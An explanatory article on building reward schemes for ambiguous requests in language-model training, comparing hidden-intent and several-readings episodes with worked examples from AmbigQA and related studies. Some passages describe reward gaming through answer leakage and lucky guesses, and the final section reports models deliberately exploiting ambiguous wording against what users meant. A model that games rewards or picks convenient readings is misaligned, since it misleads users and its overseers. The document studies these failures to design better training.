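# One Hidden Intent or Several Correct Readings: How to Build Ambiguous Tasks for Training Language Models

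## Ambiguous requests and the parts of a training episode

"How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" is an ambiguous request because the University of Louisville has men's and women's teams with different records, and the request doesn't specify which one. A language model can answer for one team, answer for both, or try to find out which team the user means. Developers influence that choice in training, when they adjust the model by showing it examples or scoring its output. Before they can score responses to an ambiguous request, they have to decide what a good response is.

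*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the question as an example of an ambiguous query, with the two teams as its meanings. The men's meaning could be split further. The men's team officially holds two titles from the NCAA, the governing body for American college sport, won in 1980 and 1986. It also won the 2013 final, but the university had to give up that title (Dwyer, 2018, *Louisville Must Vacate Its 2013 National Title After NCAA Upholds Ruling*), so a fan who counts results on the court would say three. The women's team reached the national final in 2013 for the second time in five seasons, according to Louisville Athletics' *2012-13 Year in Review*. For simplicity, this example treats the men's answer as two and the women's as zero.

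An episode is one training exchange, from the request to the reward. The request is what the user asks the model to answer or do. Its readings are the interpretations that each lead to a different answer or outcome. A reading's probability is the share of people typing those words who would mean it. For example, seven in ten people who ask about Louisville might mean the men and three in ten the women. A user's intent is the one reading that user has in mind. The user is usually simulated by a second language model instructed to play the part, because real people would be slow and expensive over thousands of episodes. The trained model responds, and a grader (a rule, a program or another model) turns the outcome into a number, the reward. Most graders compare the model's answer with a reference answer, which the dataset marks as correct.

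In Berant and colleagues' setup, a program picks one reading of the request at random and gives both the reading and the request to the simulated user. The model being trained sees only the request. If it asks a question, the simulated user answers based on the chosen reading but has instructions not to reveal that reading in full. After the model answers the request, the simulated user writes a final answer using only what the model told it, and the grader measures how many words that final answer shares with the reference answer for the chosen reading.

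The model has four responses open to it:

- Guessing is answering under one reading without saying so: "Two."
- Asking is putting a clarifying question to the user before answering: "Do you mean the men's team or the women's team?"
- Listing is answering two or more readings in one response: "The men's team has two, the women's team none."
- A stated assumption is an answer under one reading that tells the user which reading the model took: "Assuming you mean the men's team, two."

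The guess and the stated assumption contain the same number, but only the stated assumption lets a user who meant the women's team see that the number answers a different question.

### Two ways to build the episode

A designer can turn the Louisville request into two kinds of episode. In a hidden-intent episode, the designer's program secretly chooses one reading as the user's intent, and the reward depends on whether the model serves it. In a several-readings episode, the designer marks two or more readings as correct, and no single reading is the user's intent.

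Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. To account for the user's time, each question subtracts 0.1 and each additional answer in a list subtracts 0.2. In the hidden-intent episode, the simulated user replies truthfully to a question, the model then answers correctly, and the user can pick the relevant part out of a list. In the several-readings episode, the grader gives a score equal to the share of correct readings that the response answers. That episode ends with the model's first response because it has no simulated user whose intent could settle a question.

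| Response | Hidden intent, average reward | Several readings correct, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing "two" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Stated assumption, men's team | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Listing both teams | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asking | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Asking ranks first in the hidden-intent column and last in the several-readings column, although the request and the four responses are the same. Changing the penalty per question would reorder the hidden-intent column, and at 0.4 asking would come last there too. But no penalty can make asking rank first in the several-readings column, because a question on its own answers no reading, while a guess scores 0.5 without a penalty.

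When both readings count as correct, their probabilities also stop affecting the reward. A guess of "zero" earns 0.3 on average from users with a hidden intent. In the several-readings episode it earns 0.5, the same as the guess for the more common reading, so training on such episodes doesn't reward a model for learning which team people usually mean.

Guessing and answering with a stated assumption score the same when the grader checks only the answer. Berant and colleagues allow their model three actions (answer, list, ask), and their prompt counts a response that answers under one reading as a plain answer, even if the model adds a line asking whether the user meant something else. Their reward also penalizes every word, so stating the assumption lowers the model's reward.

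### How a reward changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of three training methods that recur in the experiments. It takes a request paired with a response that somebody considers good, and makes the model more likely to produce that response, token by token. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had GPT-4 write clarifying questions for this purpose and built two sets of 4,400 request-and-question pairs. SFT uses no reward. The designer instead decides what counts as good by choosing the examples, and a model trained only on ambiguous requests paired with questions learns to ask.

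Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training pushes up the quantity

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_p \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_p \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_r \mid h)}\right)$$

where $h$ is the prompt, $r_p$ the preferred response and $r_r$ the rejected one. The term $\pi_\theta(r \mid h)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ governs how closely the model stays to the copy. The quantity grows when the preferred response gains ground on the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. Only the order of the two responses counts. A designer working from the hidden-intent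 column above would label the question as preferred over the guess; a designer working from the several-readings column would label the same pair the other way round.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains on the reward itself. The model writes a group of responses to one request, the grader scores each, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, suppose a group has one response of each kind, graded against a hidden intent for the women's team. The guess and the stated assumption score 0, the list 0.8 and the question 0.9. The average is 0.425, so the question is 0.475 above it and becomes more likely. In a several-readings episode, the average also happens to be 0.425, but the question is 0.525 below it and becomes less likely.

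Seven times in ten, the hidden intent is the men's team, and guessing that team earns a full 1, more than asking does. Asking still earns more on average over many episodes, because the guess falls short by far more in the other three cases than it gains in these seven. However, the usual form of GRPO also divides each push by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a group with one response of each kind, the standard deviation is about 0.08 when the intent is the men's team, so the division makes each push about twelve times as large. When the intent is the women's team, it is about 0.43, and the pushes only a little more than double. With the reward values above, this difference is enough to favor guessing over asking on average. A designer who grades a whole group against one intent may want to leave the division out.

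Reward-driven training can also drift toward asking too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on episodes in which a model must choose whether to ask a question or answer. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question on 84% of the episodes that called for two or three.

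### AmbigQA, the shared dataset

Most of the experiments take their requests from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which builds on Natural Questions, a collection of real queries typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 of these questions. When they found more than one, they also rewrote the question separately to fit each answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had several answers.

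Questions can be ambiguous in several ways. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% left open which event the user meant. For example, a question about a couple's wedding in *Grey's Anatomy* could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Another 23% left open which person or thing the user meant, and the answers to 13% depended on the date. Often the ambiguity becomes apparent only after some research. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" seems clear until one learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

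Finding every reading is hard for people too. When Min and colleagues compared two workers' answers to the same question, the average agreement was 60.8 F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and surplus answers. Another worker therefore reviewed the development and test questions, but each training question had only one worker and no review. Berant and colleagues later found readings in the data that they considered implausible. They kept only the questions for which the label from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, ambiguous or unambiguous, matched the human label. They then removed some of the unambiguous questions, which left 1,776 training examples.

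Min and colleagues wanted systems to give the full set of answers at once rather than prolong the user's search with clarifying questions, so the dataset originally treated each ambiguous question as having several correct readings and graded a system by how much of the set it found. The dataset is easy to convert to the hidden-intent design. Zhang and colleagues create one simulated user for each annotated answer, so a question with three answers yields three hidden intents. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplies a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, again so that the user's reply can pick out one answer.

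The conversion lacks probabilities for the readings. AmbigQA records which readings a question has but not how many people mean each, and Berant and colleagues assume that all readings of a question are equally likely. For the Louisville question, that would lower the average reward for guessing the men's reading from 0.7 to 0.5 and make asking look better than it probably is. The distortion is larger for the Harry Potter question, because half of the simulated users would want the date of a premiere in Leicester Square, which few real people can have had in mind.

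### Why ordinary preference labels favour a complete answer

Many chat models go through preference training on general data, with no special treatment of ambiguity. An annotator reads the conversation and ranks several candidates for the model's next response. The annotator can judge a direct answer such as "Two" as it stands, but a clarifying question such as "The men's team or the women's?" is useful only for the answer that would follow, which the annotator never sees. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is why models so often presuppose one reading.

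The annotator also has to interpret the request. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) argues that verdicts on responses to underspecified queries, such as whether coffee is good for you, can be arbitrary when the judge has no context. Suppose that each annotator silently adopts a reading of the Louisville request, then prefers the guess if it fits that reading and the question if it doesn't. One annotator then prefers "two" 70% of the time, while a majority vote of five prefers it about 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that preference datasets with several annotators commonly merge judgements this way. The vote removes much of the influence of the minority who meant the women's team, who are the people who benefit from being asked.

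In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, for responses containing a question. They found one in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the dataset with DPO and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The longer the training ran, the less the model agreed with human supporters about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78); SFT showed no such trend. However, UltraFeedback is synthetic, so its labels reflect an annotator's bias only indirectly, and the search counted all questions, not only clarifying ones. The model also clarified in under 1% of its messages both before and after DPO, against about 3% for the humans, so DPO had very little clarifying to reduce.

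Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They ranked candidate clarifying questions for DPO using a reward model (a model that predicts which response people prefer) trained on 3.8 million preferences over single responses. Answer F1 rose from 25.9 to 28.3 with Llama 2 and from 28.8 to 29.5 with Gemma, but fell from 31.5 to 30.9 with Llama 3. Preferences over single responses seem to be a weak guide to which question is useful. Every candidate was a question, so the test did not measure how such preferences rank questions against answers.

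The behaviour of finished models fits the suspicion. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at least a year old by then. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time, partly because they also tended to call clear questions ambiguous. When asked simply to answer, even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie attribute this to the rewards used in training, but they did not test the explanation by varying those rewards. Models can also ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the untrained instruct model asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask on 73.9% of the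 ambiguous ones. A label that covers only the next response cannot correct either mistake, so Zhang and colleagues, and later *CollabLLM* (2025), score a response by the turns that follow it.

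## Episodes with one hidden intent

In a hidden-intent episode, a simulated user takes the later turns that are used to score the model's response. Suppose the program has drawn the women's team as the intent behind the Louisville question. If the model asks "The men's team or the women's?", the simulated user replies "The women's" without revealing the number, and the model then answers. The grader compares the final answer only with the reference answer for the women's team, so "Two" scores 0, although it would be correct if the user had meant the men's team.

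Designs differ in what they give the simulated user. Berant and colleagues give it the intended reading as an unambiguous question, along the lines of "How many national championships has Louisville's women's team won?" Zhang and colleagues give it the reference answer, and it has to work out which reply would point to that answer. A simulated user that has the answer can accidentally reveal it in a reply, while one that has only the question can do so only if the language model playing the user happens to know the answer.

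Outside knowledge can also enter at the grading stage. Berant and colleagues have the simulated user write the final answer, so a well-informed one could correct the trained model's mistake and earn it a reward. They therefore discard conversations where too few words of the user's final answer appear in the model's answer. In PACIFIC, one of their two datasets, the simulated user can't supply the answer from memory, because the questions concern financial documents that only the trained model can see.

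### One simulated user for every annotated answer

Zhang and colleagues simulate one user for each annotated answer to a question and run the episode once with each user, instead of sampling a single reading. They do this to produce preference pairs for DPO, which they label by what happens after the user replies.

For each request, a fine-tuned model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another model writes one direct answer. Every simulated user replies to every candidate question. A separate answering model then reads the request, the question and the reply, and produces an answer $\hat{y}_i$ for user $i$, who expects $y_i$. The score of a question is the share of the $k$ users who end up with the answer they expected:

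$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The direct answer goes through the same formula, except that all users receive the same answer. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose two users ask the Louisville question. The direct answer "two" satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. The clarifying question "The men's team or the women's?" scores 1 if the answering model can give both teams' records correctly, so asking is better. If the model can give only the men's record, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The label therefore depends on whether the model can use the reply, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous. The tie rule discourages asking only when asking gains nothing, so a question that helps one extra user out of ten still beats answering directly.

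Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way, with a small fine-tuned model playing the users. For the evaluation they switched to GPT-4 as the user, partly so that a model couldn't score well by fitting the quirks of one simulator. The test set had 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 788 had a single answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 answers on average. The score is answer-level F1 over the set of answers that the users receive. An answer counts only if it is right for the user whose reply produced it, so giving the women's record to a fan of the men's team earns nothing. For Llama 3 the results were:

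| System | Model turns | F1, unambiguous | F1, ambiguous | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, after SFT | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, after DPO on later turns | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| May ask or answer, after SFT | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
| May ask or answer, after DPO on later turns | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the advantage of asking. The direct-answer model in the first row gives one answer, which can't cover 3.7 correct ones, but when Zhang and colleagues let it give as many different answers as the question had, its F1 on ambiguous questions rose only from 19.2 to 20.2. The asking systems may also benefit from using two models, one to ask and one to answer. Merging the two into one lowered the best score from 36.5 to 34.6, still well above direct answering.

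The results are much weaker when the model may choose whether to ask. It scored 29.1, below even the model that always asked and had only plain fine-tuning. DPO raised its score by less than a point and made it ask more often. The model was also little better than random at deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked about the same share of requests picked at random. Its decisions matched the human labels of ambiguous and unambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random choice.

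The preference labels may explain part of this. They favour asking wherever a reply helps the answering model, and those requests are not the same as the ones people call ambiguous. A separate classifier, trained on the human labels to decide when to ask, agreed with those labels 59.0% of the time, but using its decisions gave a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. A designer who wants the model to ask only about real ambiguity has to reward that directly, because rewarding the outcome doesn't guarantee it.

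### Replies that carry part of the answer

Asking clarifying questions improved F1 by 11.7 points on the unambiguous questions and by 12.5 on the ambiguous ones. If asking helped only by revealing which reading the user meant, the gain on the unambiguous questions should have been close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the correct answer even when the request is clear. They also suspect that a request can be ambiguous to a language model but clear to people. Some support for this comes from two sets of training questions they built, one from answers that human annotators had listed and the other from the different answers Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. After DPO, Llama 3 models scored 34.9 when trained on the first set and 36.4 when trained on the second. Some of the 788 questions labeled "unambiguous" probably also have a second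 reading that the human annotators missed.

Another possibility is that the replies contain part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this; it is an inference from the design and the published examples. The simulated user has access to the expected answer. In the evaluation, the prompt tells GPT-4 not to include the answer in its reply, and a program treats any reply containing the full answer as no reply, but neither safeguard prevents partial hints.

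One of their examples concerns the release date of the film *Sea of Monsters*. The direct-answer model gave 26 March 2010. The asking model first asked whether the user meant the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the model then gave the correct date, 7 August 2013. There was only one such film, so the question resolved no ambiguity, but the reply supplied the year. Another example asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. The direct answer named only Kailash Satyarthi. After the reply "The individuals who won", which implied more than one winner, the model named both Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai.

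Not every example includes a hint. In one, the model asked which platform the user meant for an episode of a video game. The user replied "all platforms", which gives no information about the date, but the model still corrected its answer from October to August 2017. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to show clarifying questions at their most helpful, so we can't use them to judge how common hints are.

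Training may even have encouraged these hints. The preference data came from the training portion of Natural Questions, where only about 10% of questions have several distinct answers. Most requests would therefore have had just one simulated user, and one clarifying question could beat another only if the reply to it made the expected answer easier to find. A question that offers two release years to somebody who wants a release date would do well by that measure. Repeating the evaluation with a simulated user that sees the reworded question instead of the answer would test this. If hints explain the gain on unambiguous questions, most of that gain should disappear.

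A designer can also have an ordinary program, rather than the language model, choose what to reveal. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. The program stores what the user wants as a list of requirements. When the agent asks a question, a language model identifies the requirement it concerns, using only coded labels with the values hidden. The program then selects which value to release, and the language model puts that value into words. A separate check records what the reply actually disclosed.

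### Why the best-scoring sample is often a lucky guess

A common way to train on rewards is to sample many conversations, fine-tune the model on those with the highest scores, and repeat. Berant and colleagues use such a method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). A weakness of this method is that when the intent is hidden, a lucky guess gets the highest score.

Take two equally likely readings and the prices used earlier, where a correct answer earns 1 and a question costs 0.1. Asking reliably earns 0.9. Guessing earns 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5. If the model guesses $n$ times and each guess has probability $p$ of matching the intent, the chance that at least one matches is

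$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With eight guesses at even odds, the chance that at least one is right is $1-0.5^8$, or 99.6%. The top-scoring conversation will therefore almost always be a guess, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to guess, even though asking scores nearly twice as high on average. Adding more readings helps only a little. With four equally likely readings, at least one of eight guesses is still right 90% of the time. Taking more samples makes the problem worse. Berant and colleagues use 192 conversations in training, and in a single pool of that size, even a one-in-fifty guess would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

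This problem arises when training discards the failed episodes. A method such as GRPO also uses the low scores, so each wrong guess makes guessing less likely, and the effect of lucky guesses tends to average out over many episodes, provided the designer accounts for the rescaling of scores by their standard deviation. Zhang, Knox and Choi also avoid the problem, because their labels come from checking one direct answer against every user's intent.

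Methods that keep only the best samples can avoid favoring lucky guesses by choosing the type of response first and the individual conversation second. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) did this for a different task in *Don't lie to your friends*. Several copies of a model answered factual questions together, some of them could search a text collection, and each search lowered the shared reward. Selecting individual conversations by reward would have favored correct guesses made without a search. They instead grouped the conversations by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer", and calculated the average reward of each group. If the highest average passed a threshold, they trained on the best conversation in that group.

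Berant and colleagues add an average over readings. For a request with readings $i_1, \dots, i_n$ of probability $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they select the action sequence

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\, \bar{R}(s, i_j)$$

where $\bar{R}(s, i_j)$ is the average reward of the conversations that followed sequence $s$ while the user had reading $i_j$ in mind. They treat the readings as equally likely. Averaging within each reading first protects against a lopsided sample. Suppose the model guessed "two" eight times and the men's team happened to be the intent in six of them. The plain average is 0.75. Averaged by reading, it is 1 for the men's team and 0 for the women's, which gives the correct 0.5.

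After selecting a sequence, Berant and colleagues train the model on that sequence's best conversation for each reading. If the selected sequence includes asking, the Louisville question yields two examples that open with a clarifying question and end in different answers, each correct for its user. The trained model changes its response when the penalty for questions or words changes.

The second step can reintroduce some luck. When questions are penalized heavily enough that answering directly scores higher, the best conversation is a guess of "two" for the men's reading and "zero" for the women's. The rule puts both into the training set as responses to the same request. That does no harm if the readings are equally likely. But if seven in ten users mean the men's team, a model that learns to split its guesses evenly is right half the time, while one that always answers "two" is right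 70% of the time. In that case, a designer could keep only the answer with the highest average score.

### Fixed and redrawn intents

So far, any of a request's readings could be the intended one in a given episode. A designer could build a simpler dataset by drawing one intent for each request in advance, storing it, and reusing it every time the request comes up in training.

If the program stores the intent, the model can memorise the answer. Suppose the program drew the women's team. Guessing "zero" then earns 1 on every pass through the data, while asking earns 0.9, so the model learns to say "zero" without asking and earns the full reward in training. But if seven in ten real users mean the men's team and the program drew the stored intent at those odds, a memorised answer will suit a new user with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If the program redraws the intent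 each time, no single guess can earn more than 0.7 on average, so asking still earns more.

A stored intent is less harmful if the model sees each request only once, because it cannot memorise individual answers. It can still learn patterns across requests, for example that "Louisville basketball" and "Kentucky basketball" usually mean the men's teams. These patterns are useful if the stored intents reflect what people mean. If the designer took the first answer on each annotator's list, the model learns the annotators' habits instead.

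Berant and colleagues redraw intents from the listed readings, while Zhang, Knox and Choi run every reading, which removes the randomness but requires one conversation per reading. Neither group compares its design with stored intents, so the case for redrawing depends on the reward arithmetic. It is still unknown how quickly a large model would memorise a default reading.

### Rewarding the question itself

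All these designs score a question by the answer it leads to, which requires a list of readings with a reference answer for each. An alternative is to reward the model for asking what a person would have asked.

Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, apply this to questions about pictures. In one example, a driver shows a photo of the road and asks whether driving in the left lane is allowed. The picture and the question are both clear, but the answer depends on the country. They collected 266 such pairs, each missing one piece of context, and attached a reference question that a person had checked, here "In which country was this photo taken?" One model decides whether to ask, a second writes the question and a third answers. They trained the second with GRPO on 186 of the pairs, using the sum of five rewards:

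| What the reward checks | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the reference question, as rated by GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0 |
| Form: ends in a question mark and has under 50 words | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The user's reply changes the final answer | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Wording suits the kind of context that is missing | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Few words in common with the original request | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Resemblance can contribute 1.0 of the possible 2.6 points, more than any other item. The last item guards against a form of leakage in which the model repeats the request as a question and the simulated user does the task for it. For example, when asked to convert the time on a 12-hour clock to the 24-hour format, an untrained model asked, "What is the current time on a 24-hour clock?" and the simulated user told it.

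No item depends on whether the final answer is right. The third rewards any change in the answer, even one for the worse. For the driving photo, the trained model asked whether the road was one-way or two-way. When told it was two-way, it said driving on the left was not allowed, which doesn't follow without knowing the country. If it would have answered yes without being told, as the untrained model did, the exchange would have received the full 0.5.

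Cao and colleagues tested the reward by removing parts of it and measuring how effective the resulting questions were. With a 2-billion-parameter model, effectiveness fell from 0.248 with all five items to 0.101 with only resemblance and form. The scale can be inferred from the third reward, which gives 0.5 when a question changes the answer and −0.3 when it doesn't. If 68.5% of questions change the answer, the average is 0.248, and Cao and colleagues report a score of 0.685 for the same model elsewhere. On that scale, 0.101 means that about half of the questions changed the answer, compared with 59% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference questions. So imitating a good question isn't enough. It is harder to tell whether imitation helps at all, because every version they tested kept resemblance in the reward. The measure also favours the full reward, which includes effectiveness as one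 of its items, and the test set had only about 40 ambiguous pairs.

The 7-billion-parameter model's questions changed the answer 81% of the time, but the system answered only 45% of the test questions correctly, even when Cao and colleagues supplied the correct decision about whether to ask. Some of those errors may come from the simulated user. In this evaluation, GPT-4o made up a plausible reply from the picture, with no hidden intent to guide it. If that reply placed the photo in Greece but the reference answer was for Germany, a sensible answer about Greece could be marked wrong.

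Rewarding a question for resembling a reference question is useful where nobody can list the readings, because one good reference question is easier to write than an answer for every country. But this reward doesn't measure whether the answering model can use the reply, and it penalises good questions that differ from the reference.

### Users who misstate or change what they want

The simulated user in these episodes is unusually easy to help. It always wants one of the readings of its request, never changes its mind, and doesn't mind clarifying questions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues built their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, to drop all three assumptions. The benchmark tests agents rather than training them, but it shows what a model trained only with easy users might face.

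The episodes start from existing tasks in a simulated online shop and in customer service for a retailer and an airline. In one shopping task, the user wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20, and 14 possible purchases would satisfy them. A language model then rewrites the request to introduce one of eleven kinds of fault. In one version, the price limit becomes "options that fit my budget", and 25 purchases now match the wording. The same model and a second one each check what changed and must agree, and a program runs both versions to confirm that the change has the expected effect.

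An omitted price still fits the hidden-intent design, because the user's real limit is one possible reading of "my budget". Other faults don't fit. If the user mistakenly asks for a colour they don't want, no reading of the request matches their intent, so a program that draws intents from the list of readings would never produce this user. The model has to notice that something is wrong with the request itself.

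The user also has limited patience, which starts at 10 points and drops by 2 for each question and by 4 for each rejected proposal. The intent can change during the conversation without announcement. The user may add a requirement, drop one, swap black for grey or want something else entirely. A question from the agent can trigger the change, as when a shop assistant asks about colour and the customer starts to consider grey. The user's later replies and the grading are then based on the new intent.

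With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the average success scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Never asks | Asks freely | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail customer service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Airline customer service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking freely still helped with these difficult users, though only slightly in the shop tasks. One method that tracked its own uncertainty in detail scored 45.6 there, lower than an agent that never asked. Asking helped more when the request had several faults at once. In airline tasks where the request had four faults, an agent that never asked scored 6.8, while one that asked freely scored 46.5.

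Lucky guesses are also a problem here, though a milder one. Zhang, Chao and colleagues split the success score by whether the agent had found out every hidden requirement before it acted. For the agent that asked freely in the online shop, 62% of the score on tasks with hidden requirements came from cases where it acted before finding them all out. Some of that score reflects reasonable inference from context and some reflects luck, but a reward based only on the outcome is the same for both.

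A user's change of mind can cause a different kind of failure, in which the agent acts on the previous intent. In the retail tasks, when the agent that asked freely failed after a change in the correct outcome, 72% of its final actions would have been correct before the change. An episode with a fixed intent would have rewarded those actions in full. In the online shop the figure was only 8%, so outdated intents are not the main cause of failure in every setting.

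We don't know how often real users behave like this. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which their judges strictly agreed, 23.7% had a request that didn't match the user's intent. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. But the company can't release the data, and the intents were the platform's own annotations, so outsiders can't check how well the annotations captured what users wanted. The rate of change in the benchmark is a design choice. Each scheduled opportunity has a 60% chance of changing the intent, and for the standard user the first opportunity comes at the start.

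That timing matters if the design is reused for training. The program applies any change that is due before it grades a proposal, so an agent that acts at once can fail because the user changed their mind a moment earlier and hadn't said so. No response to the original request could have prevented that failure, and counting such failures in the reward adds noise to training. A designer could avoid most of this noise by allowing a change only when the agent can still discover it, for instance just before the user's next reply.

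## Episodes in which several readings are correct

When a dataset marks both answers to the Louisville question as correct, the grader has to compare a response that may contain several answers with a set of reference answers. Suppose the set has $n$ answers, and the model gives $m$ answers, of which $h$ match different members of the set. A designer can choose among three grading rules:

- Any-correct pays 1 if $h$ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.
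- Coverage pays $h/n$, the share of correct readings that the response answers.
- Answer-level F1 pays the harmonic mean of coverage, $h/n$, and precision, $h/m$. This simplifies to $2h/(m+n)$.

For the Louisville question, $n$ is 2, and the rules score four possible responses as follows:

| Response | Any-correct | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The men's team has two." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "The men's team has two, the women's none." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
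| "The men's team has two, the women's one." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean the men's team or the women's?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model has answered correctly for the men's team and could add an answer for the women's team that is right with probability $c$. Under any-correct, the response already earns the maximum reward of 1, so adding the second answer can't increase it.

Under coverage, the response earns ½ without the second answer. With it, the average reward is

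$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2}$$

so a second answer pays whenever $c$ is above zero. A wild guess that is right one time in fifty still raises the average reward by 0.01.

Under F1, the average with the second answer is also ½ + $c$/2, because a wrong second answer lowers the score to ½. But the response earns ⅔ if it stops after the men's team. The second answer therefore pays only if

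$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2} > \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The same calculation for longer lists gives a threshold of $h/(m+n)$, half the response's current F1. If a question has four readings and the model has answered one correctly, the next answer needs a one-in-five chance of being right. After three correct answers, it needs a three-in-seven chance. The threshold under F1 therefore rises as the model adds correct answers, whereas under coverage it stays at zero. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trains a question-answering model on a rescaled version of F1, which leaves these thresholds unchanged.

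A designer can also subtract a penalty for each extra answer. With the penalty of 0.2 used earlier, a second answer raises the expected reward under coverage only if $c/2$ exceeds 0.2, which means the answer must have more than a 40% chance of being right.

### Why any-correct favours the easiest reading

Any-correct gives a model no reason to ask a clarifying question. Even if the designer adds a simulated user who replies, the maximum reward is still 1, which the model could have earned by answering whichever reading it knew how to answer. Unless the reply happens to contain a hint about the answer, asking adds a turn without improving the model's chance of earning that reward.

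The rule also favors the reading that the model is most likely to answer correctly, whether or not people mean it. The men's record is harder here because a model may be unsure whether to count the 2013 title. Suppose the model would be right 80% of the time about the men's team and 98% of the time about the women's. It would then earn 0.80 on average for answering about the men's team and 0.98 for answering "none" about the women's, although seven in ten users wanted the men's record.

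Listing both answers would earn slightly more, 0.996, because the second can still be right if the first is wrong. But the rule doesn't require the second answer to address a different reading. Giving both "two" and "three" for the men's team would work just as well, and a small penalty for extra answers would remove the incentive to give more than one.

Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a model can pick up this habit without recognising that a request is ambiguous. A model that does recognise the ambiguity could exploit it deliberately, by working out what the user meant and then choosing a more convenient reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether models can do this. They gave each model a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request.

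In their first experiment, the prompt told the model that it had a stock of some object, such as gold rings, and should keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving away a single ring satisfies the request only on a strained reading. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), although in a separate multiple-choice test it always chose the answer that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Both models tended to give away one object even when they had 10,000, and the object's price made no difference.

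The second experiment used rules whose meaning depends on how the reader groups "and" and "or". In one card game, a player earned 10 points for a card that was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. For a heart-shaped black card with an H, one grouping gives 10 points and the other 90. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a copy that swapped the two amounts, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Several models scored above 50, which means they changed their grouping to suit the payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this the most among the proprietary models, but its score was still far below 100.

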